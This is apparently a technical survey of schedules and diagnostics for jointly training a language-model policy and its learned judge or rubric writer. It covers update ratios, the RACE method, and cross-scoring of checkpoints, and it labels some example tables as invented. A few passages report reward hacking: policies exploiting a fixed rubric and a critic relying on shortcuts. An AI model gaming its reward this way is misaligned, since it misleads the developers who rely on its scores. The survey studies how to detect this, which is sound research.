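In a personal research post, *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, Sarr (2026) varied the judge's update schedule in a toy setting without language that is small enough to measure exactly. Each output is a sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible outputs, each with a fixed true quality. The policy and the judge are small recurrent networks. The judge starts out partly aligned with true quality and then retrains on the policy's own data. Sarr ran the baseline, in which both models update together, with five random seeds.

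| Condition | Final quality | Judge's rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Both models update together | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen judge | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Average of several judges | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Judge reset at intervals | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| One judge update per ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| The same, with a few true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Constant grounding in true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

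In the baseline, quality rose sharply in the first iteration and then barely changed. By the third iteration, the policy wrote almost the same output every time. The judge's scores kept rising while their agreement with true quality fell, as one would expect if the policy and judge shared an error.

Slowing the judge helped much more than freezing it. Sarr tried one judge update per 2, 5 and 10 policy updates, and the slowest did best, so the ideal ratio in this toy setup may be above ten. But the gain of 0.32 probably overstates the effect, because one baseline run settled on a much worse output than the others and lowered the average. Averaging several judges removed that bad run and gave an average of 1.75, though Sarr thinks it didn't raise the level that the other runs reached. Avoiding one bad run could therefore account for about half of the gain. The gain may also be overstated because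 Sarr reports only the best setting for each remedy.

The slowed judge still drifted, and its correlation with true quality ended at 0.67, compared with 0.72 for the judge that never updated. This fits the earlier two-equation model, in which slowing a judge that learns from the policy delays a shared error but doesn't remove it. Constant grounding did better than any schedule, though Sarr treats it as an upper bound because it gives the judge direct access to true quality.

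### Schedule experiments with language models

Li and colleagues tested phases of 2, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. The policies averaged 67.9%, 68.5%, 68.6%, 69.3% and 68.7% on twelve benchmarks. Half the gap between the 2-step and 50-step schedules comes from HumanEval+, a coding test with 164 problems, so the best phase length is uncertain. The policy and the rubric writer always had equal numbers of steps, so the experiment did not test other update ratios.

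The 100-step schedule produced the most accurate rubrics on a fixed test but not the best policy, so anyone using that test to choose a schedule would have chosen the wrong one. Li and colleagues think the policy was worse because the rubrics adapted less closely to its current answers.

Training the rubric writer jointly with the policy averaged 69.3%, against 68.0% and 68.3% for two versions that trained the rubric writer first and then froze it. But the joint run learned from comparisons between newer and older policy answers, which don't exist until the policy starts training. When two joint runs used the same kinds of comparison as the two sequential versions, each averaged 68.6%, so the schedule itself accounted for only 0.6 and 0.3 points of the improvement.

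Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarise posts, and compared retraining the judge after every 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 policy samples. They reused old comparisons instead of collecting new labels, giving more weight to those whose answers the current policy was still likely to write. Retraining every 100,000 samples gave the best policy according to a gold judge. They suspect this is because PPO's value model restarts at each retraining and gives poor baselines until it has relearned. That reason wouldn't apply to GRPO, which has no value model.

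Much of the method's benefit may come from updating the KL reference rather than from retraining the judge. Moving the reference to a more recent policy, without retraining the judge, raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Also retraining the judge once raised it only to 68.6%, and a second retraining brought it to 71.7%. Each result comes from a single run.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* found that continuous updates did better than retraining every 400 batches, but the periodic version also restarted both models, and the researchers tested no other interval. They also tried lowering the learning rate to stop continuous training from collapsing, but this only delayed the collapse and produced a worse policy than adding a constant to the reward did.

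Evidence from outside language-model training suggests that the size of changes matters as well as their frequency. Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated agents to spread out over a set of landmarks. The agents succeeded 74.4% of the time without a bonus. Adding a bonus whose weights came from a frozen language model and kept changing during training cut success to 15.2%, although the bonus was only about 5% as large as the main reward. Smoothing the weight changes with a moving average raised success to 86.7%.

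The trouble arose partly because the agents learned from stored experience, whose rewards still reflected old weights. Training on fresh rollouts avoids this. A system that reuses stored answers should rescore them whenever the judge changes.

### Switching when scores stop separating answers

A fixed schedule does not depend on whether the judge's scores are still useful. Under EvoLM's 50-step phases, advantage collapse rose from 29% of prompts at step 800 to 44% at step 1,000. Chen and colleagues measured this on only 100 prompts, so the rise is about two standard errors.

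Discarding collapsed prompts keeps them from diluting the policy's update, but sampling them still takes computation. Li and colleagues write that EvoLM keeps sampling until it has 64 prompts whose answers differ in score. It would have to try about 114 prompts per batch at a collapse rate of 44%, and about 90 at 29%.

The right remedy depends on why the scores are equal. If the policy has written the same essay eight times, no rubric can usefully rank the copies. If the eight essays differ in quality but all score 0.9, the rubric needs work. RACE, Chen and colleagues' own method, separates these cases in every batch of policy training:

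1. It flags a prompt if the standard deviation of its eight scores is at most 0.03, or if at least 70% of the pairs of answers are tied.
2. If the answers to a flagged prompt are similar in both wording and meaning, it drops the prompt from the policy's update.
3. If the answers differ, it treats the rubric as the problem. It drops the prompt from the policy's update and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for training the rubric writer.
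4. The policy trains on the prompts that were not flagged.

These thresholds are starting values, which a controller adjusts so that RACE sets aside about 20% of prompts. The tie rule can discard useful prompts. If seven of eight answers have the same score, 21 of the 28 pairs (75%) are tied. RACE would initially flag that prompt even if the eighth answer were clearly worse, a difference GRPO could learn from.

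RACE also determines when to change phase. The policy phase ends when about 40% of prompts, by a running average, have high scores with little spread. The writer then trains until its average reward over five steps is no more than 0.005 above the average for the previous five. A second controller adjusts both limits to steer the phases towards 25 policy steps and 12 writer steps. The policy phases averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second, which suggests that scores saturated sooner as the policy improved.

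During its phase, the writer earns reward for rubrics that separate each stored pair in the same direction as the old rubric did. The reward reaches its maximum once the new gap is as large as the old one, or once it reaches 0.05 if the old gap was smaller than that. That direction isn't checked against any outside label, and it comes from a rubric that had just failed to separate most of the answers. The switching rule doesn't check it either, so a rubric that ranked answers backwards with a wide spread of scores would not trigger an update.

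### What RACE gained

After 500 policy updates, RACE's policy averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for EvoLM, and scored higher on all eight. RACE also needed only 200 writer updates, compared with 500 for EvoLM. About a third of the lead comes from BBH, a set of reasoning tasks on which EvoLM's variants ranged from 61% to 71%. Without BBH, the average lead falls from 1.7 points to 1.3. The eight benchmarks also leave out HumanEval+, where EvoLM made its largest gains. Chen and colleagues took EvoLM's benchmark scores from published results.

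The table shows what happened when they changed one part of RACE at a time.

| Version | Policy's average score |
|---|---|
| Full RACE | 73.0% |
| Thresholds stay at their starting values | 72.1% |
| Writer trains on uniformly sampled data instead of rubric failures | 71.4% |
| Random phase lengths | 71.4% |
| Target phases of 10 and 5 steps | 71.4% |
| Fixed 50-step phases | 71.3% |
| Policy trains on every prompt | 70.8% |

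Most of these changes removed nearly all of RACE's lead over EvoLM. This may be because the parts depend on one another, or because the default settings happen to suit these benchmarks. The results also don't include a fixed schedule of 25 policy steps and 12 writer steps, so it's unclear whether RACE gained from waiting for scores to saturate or from giving the writer shorter phases.

Advantage collapse still affected 24.5% of prompts overall under RACE, but it did not increase over the run. In 95.5% of the collapsed cases, every answer scored at least 0.8, so the rubrics were usually too easy.

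### Choosing a starting ratio

None of these experiments gives a ratio that developers can copy into a new system, but together they suggest a way to choose a first value:

1. Start from the supply of labels, because updating the judge more often than new labels arrive adds little. If a program checks every rollout, update the judge on every batch. PRIME and Cooper both did better this way than with a frozen judge, though neither was compared with a slower schedule.
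2. If the judge learns from the policy's own answers without outside labels, start with about ten policy updates per judge update. This number rests on Sarr's toy alone. Add outside labels if any are available, since slower updates only buy time.
3. For a rubric writer, start with policy phases of 25 to 50 steps and writer phases no longer than that. EvoLM and RACE both did worse with much shorter phases, but they used the same base model, prompts and grader, so they are hardly independent evidence. Ending the writer's phase when its reward levels off rests on RACE alone.
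4. Run short trials at about a third of the chosen ratio and at three times it, with the same learning rates and number of policy updates. Compare the policies using outside labels. If the differences are no larger than those between random seeds, choose the cheapest schedule.

The starting ratio may need to change during the run. If the judge becomes less accurate on current answers, as measured against outside labels, it should be updated more often, provided that its training labels are sound. If the policy's behaviour swings back and forth, a lower learning rate for the judge is worth trying first, because it makes the judge change more slowly without making its data older.

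## Telling improvement from chasing and from shared error

Whatever schedule developers choose, they need a way to tell whether the two models are getting better. Most people look first at the average reward, but when the judge is changing too, a rise may come from a better policy or a more lenient judge. To separate the two, write S(P, J) for the average score that judge J gives to policy P's answers. Between two checkpoints, the reward changes by

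S(P₂, J₂) − S(P₁, J₁) = [S(P₂, J₁) − S(P₁, J₁)] + [S(P₂, J₂) − S(P₂, J₁)].

The first bracket is the policy's gain according to the old judge, and the second is how much more leniently the new judge scores the new answers. The reward curve shows only their sum. A curve that stays at 0.60 may combine a gain of 0.08 with a judge that has become 0.08 stricter, and a rise from 0.60 to 0.70 may combine a loss of 0.05 with a judge that has become 0.15 more lenient. Cooper's reward stayed near 0.5 while its policy improved, whereas in Sarr's toy setting the judge's scores kept rising after true quality had stalled.

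### What to measure, and what it costs

If a program checks every answer, the judge's accuracy on current rollouts takes almost no effort to measure. Cui and colleagues paired correct rollouts with wrong ones and counted how often the judge scored the correct one higher. This works best before the judge trains on those answers, since afterwards it has seen their labels. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) describes a similar measurement, in which a frozen verifier's error rate rose as the policy improved, while joint updates lowered it. Accuracy on individual steps is harder to track. The mathematics problems in *RL Tango* had no step labels, so the researchers could track only the accuracy of the verifier's final verdicts during training.

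Plain accuracy is misleading when most answers are correct. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses the Matthews correlation coefficient instead:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and TN count the judge's correct approvals and correct rejections, and FP and FN count its wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that approves everything is 90% accurate, and so is one that approves 85 of the correct answers and rejects five of the ten wrong ones. The first gets an MCC of 0 by convention, and the second gets 0.44.

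The labels that train the judge need checking too. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge on pairs of answers, using how each answer was made to assume which was better. In some pairs, the assumption was that a model trained to solve tasks would answer better than one trained to set them. In others, it was that an answer assembled from subtasks would beat a single attempt. The paper then used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge which answer was better. Claude agreed with the assumption about solvers 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later. It agreed with the assumption about subtasks only 21.1% of the time in the first round, but between 70% and 80% later. By Claude's verdicts, most of the early subtask labels trained the judge to prefer the worse answer. A check like this takes two model calls per pair, one for each order of presentation.

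True quality on a small outside-labelled set takes the most work to measure. With 400 comparisons between the current policy and a fixed earlier one, the win rate has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a true advantage much smaller than 55% to 45% is hard to detect. At three minutes each, 400 comparisons take 20 hours per checkpoint. The judge must not be trained on these labels. A team that uses them to choose the best checkpoint needs a second set for reporting the result, because choosing the highest score favours lucky checkpoints. Chu and colleagues used the same benchmarks to choose stopping points and to report results.

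Average quality can rise while a particular fault becomes more common. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a writing policy against a fixed rubric. The policy's benchmark score rose from 54.9 to 56.3, but the rate of known reward-hacking patterns in its answers also rose, from 7.7% to 13.8%. The researchers had listed these patterns before comparing methods.

Measuring the variety of answers and the share of prompts whose answers all get the same score takes almost no extra computation, since GRPO already samples several answers to each prompt. A sudden loss of variety is a warning, although answers to a problem with one solution ought to converge. Score differences don't show whether the judge is right. In Li and colleagues' roleplay experiments, the method with the widest spread of scores within a prompt produced a policy that scored 59.6, below the starting model's 60.9.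 EvoRS had less than half that spread, and its policy scored 65.7. High accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't guarantee useful rewards either. *TraceForge* (2026) describes a small critic that achieved it by relying on shortcuts, but gave the larger model it was judging nothing to learn from.

### Scoring every policy with every judge

For the most informative test, developers end each round by saving checkpoints of the policy and the judge it trained against. Every saved policy then answers the same held-out prompts, and every saved judge scores all the answers.

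The next three tables use invented numbers. Policy P1 trained against judge J1, P2 against J2, and P3 against J3, so the diagonal from top left to bottom right contains the scores that the reward curve would plot. The judges may use different scales, so only scores in the same row are comparable. The last row gives the percentage of answers that outside graders accept.

| Healthy training (invented) | P1 | P2 | P3 |
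|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| J2 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| J3 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Outside graders | 52% | 60% | 67% |

The reward curve is flat here, at 0.60, 0.62 and 0.61, because the judge became stricter as the policy improved. J1 slightly prefers P2 to P3, as an outdated judge might. The other judges and the outside graders prefer each policy to the one before it.

| Chasing (invented) | P1 | P2 | P3 |
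|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| J2 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| J3 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Outside graders | 55% | 54% | 55% |

In this case P1 pads its answers, P2 is terse, and P3 pads again. Each judge prefers the policy that trained against it. This is weak evidence of chasing, since any policy learns some of its judge's quirks. The stronger evidence is that J2 prefers P1 to P3 and J3 prefers P1 to P2, because both judges rank an older policy above a newer one.

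| Shared error (invented) | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| J2 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| J3 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Outside graders | 55% | 54% | 51% |

Every judge rates the policy as improving, and without the last row this would look like the best of the three runs. With 500 prompts, the fall from 55% to 51% has a standard error of about 3.2 points, which is too large to establish that quality declined but small enough to rule out a gain close to the healthy run's 15 points.

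Comparing judge checkpoints with one another can reveal chasing, because the judges disagree, but it cannot reveal an error they all share. An early judge may disagree with later ones because it was saved before the error arose or because it is out of date, and outside labels are needed to tell which.

Three checkpoints and 500 prompts require 1,500 answers, 4,500 judge scores and 1,500 outside verdicts. The spacing of the checkpoints also matters. One of the cycles in the two-equation model took about 16 steps, so checkpoints saved every 16 steps would record the policy at the same point each time and miss the swings.

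### Cross-scoring in published work

The idea predates its use with language models. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) matched each of 20 checkpoints of an image generator with each of 20 checkpoints of the detector it trained against. They turned the results into chess-style skill ratings, which tracked an established measure of image quality. The ratings still worked without the matches between distant checkpoints, but those matches are worth keeping for detecting chasing because they can show an old policy beating a new one. Olsson and colleagues also warn that the ratings are only relative, and that a generator can rate well even if its images have little variety.

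A full table of results between checkpoints shows patterns that can't be seen in a single rating. In *ShuttleArena* (2026), which trains players of simulated badminton, later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but not always. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained language models against each other at OpenAI, and later checkpoints of one model did better against nearly all checkpoints of its opponent.

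*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a language-model version with outside labels. One model writes mathematics questions and another, the solver, answers them. The solver's majority vote acts as the judge, so the table compares solvers on questions from different rounds rather than under different judges. Each of three rounds contributed 200 questions, and GPT-4o supplied the reference answers. The figures are percentages.

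| Questions from | Starting model | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 | Majority-vote labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 48.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 61.0 | 79.0 |
| Round 2 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 51.5 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Round 3 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 63.0 |

Accuracy on each solver's own round of questions fell from 59.0% for Solver 1 to 51.5% for Solver 2 and 50.5% for Solver 3, as the questions became harder. Solver 3 did best on every round's questions, but its lead over Solver 1 averages only 2.0 points and each percentage has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the improvement after the first round is uncertain. There is no sign of chasing, since Solver 2 did worse than the other two solvers on its own round's questions.

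The last column is more concerning because the labels became less accurate every round. In a longer run, the average on mathematics benchmarks fell from 49.1 to 46.5 in the fourth round. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar fall in another system, VisPlay, from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

Models do not all collapse at the same label accuracy. Huang and colleagues' smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 48.8% were correct. These figures are based on grading by Gemini, which was harsher than GPT-4o. GPT-4o graded 63% of the 4-billion-parameter model's third-round labels as correct. The trend in label accuracy is therefore more reliable than its level, provided the grader stays the same.

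### Responding to each diagnosis

| Diagnosis | Reward curve | Saved judges | Outside labels | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Any shape | Most prefer later policies | Quality rises | Continue |
| Stale judge | Usually rises | The current judge misranks new answers | Quality stalls or falls | Update the judge on current answers |
| Chasing | Often swings, but may look flat | Each prefers its own policy, and old policies can win | No lasting gain | Slow or restore the judge, and replay old answers |
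| Shared error | Usually rises | All prefer later policies | No gain | Buy labels or stop |
| Advantage collapse | Levels off | Scores within a prompt are equal | Quality levels off | Change the prompts or the criteria |

The easiest change to try for chasing is lowering the judge's learning rate. If the swings continue, the judge can also train on stored answers from earlier policies, as in Cai and colleagues' replay buffer. *ShuttleArena* offers some support for this from work outside language models, where training against a wider range of past opponents delayed when progress levelled off.

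Developers can also reject a bad judge update before it affects the policy. Every five policy steps, EvoRS can propose several revised judges and score the same recent rollouts with each revision and the current judge. It keeps the current judge unless a revision fixes the fault it targets without scoring sound answers less accurately. When Li and colleagues removed the option to reject every revision, the final policy scored 1.8 points lower on roleplay and 0.2 lower on writing. This comparison can prevent a harmful update, but it could miss an error in the revised judge if the models used to show improvement share that error.

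If a bad update has already done damage, restoring the judge and policy from the same checkpoint is safer than restoring the judge alone, which would then have to score answers unlike those it learned from. Sarr's periodic judge resets helped some runs find better outputs but destabilised others. Restoring both models also brings back the conditions that led to the swings, so the learning rate or the training data has to change as well.

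Developers need outside labels to detect an error that the model and judge share, particularly for answers whose scores have risen most since the early checkpoints. Updating the judge more slowly gives developers time to collect these labels. Filtering the training data by how much the model's own answers agree is a poor substitute. For R-Zero, Huang and colleagues kept only questions on which the solver's answers agreed to a moderate degree, partly to remove badly posed ones. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Sol rated 76.5% of R-Zero's questions valid in the first round and 39.5% in the fifth. Of the fifth-round questions that passed the filter, only 27.6% were rated valid.

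If nobody can supply reliable labels, the best choice is to stop and go back to the checkpoint with the highest outside score. But one fall in that score is not enough reason to stop. Chu and colleagues ended each run when average benchmark scores began to drop. The same rule could have ended PRIME's run at its small dip after step 80, with nearly half of its total gain still to come. Waiting for a second fall uses some extra computation but loses no progress if the earlier checkpoints have been saved.
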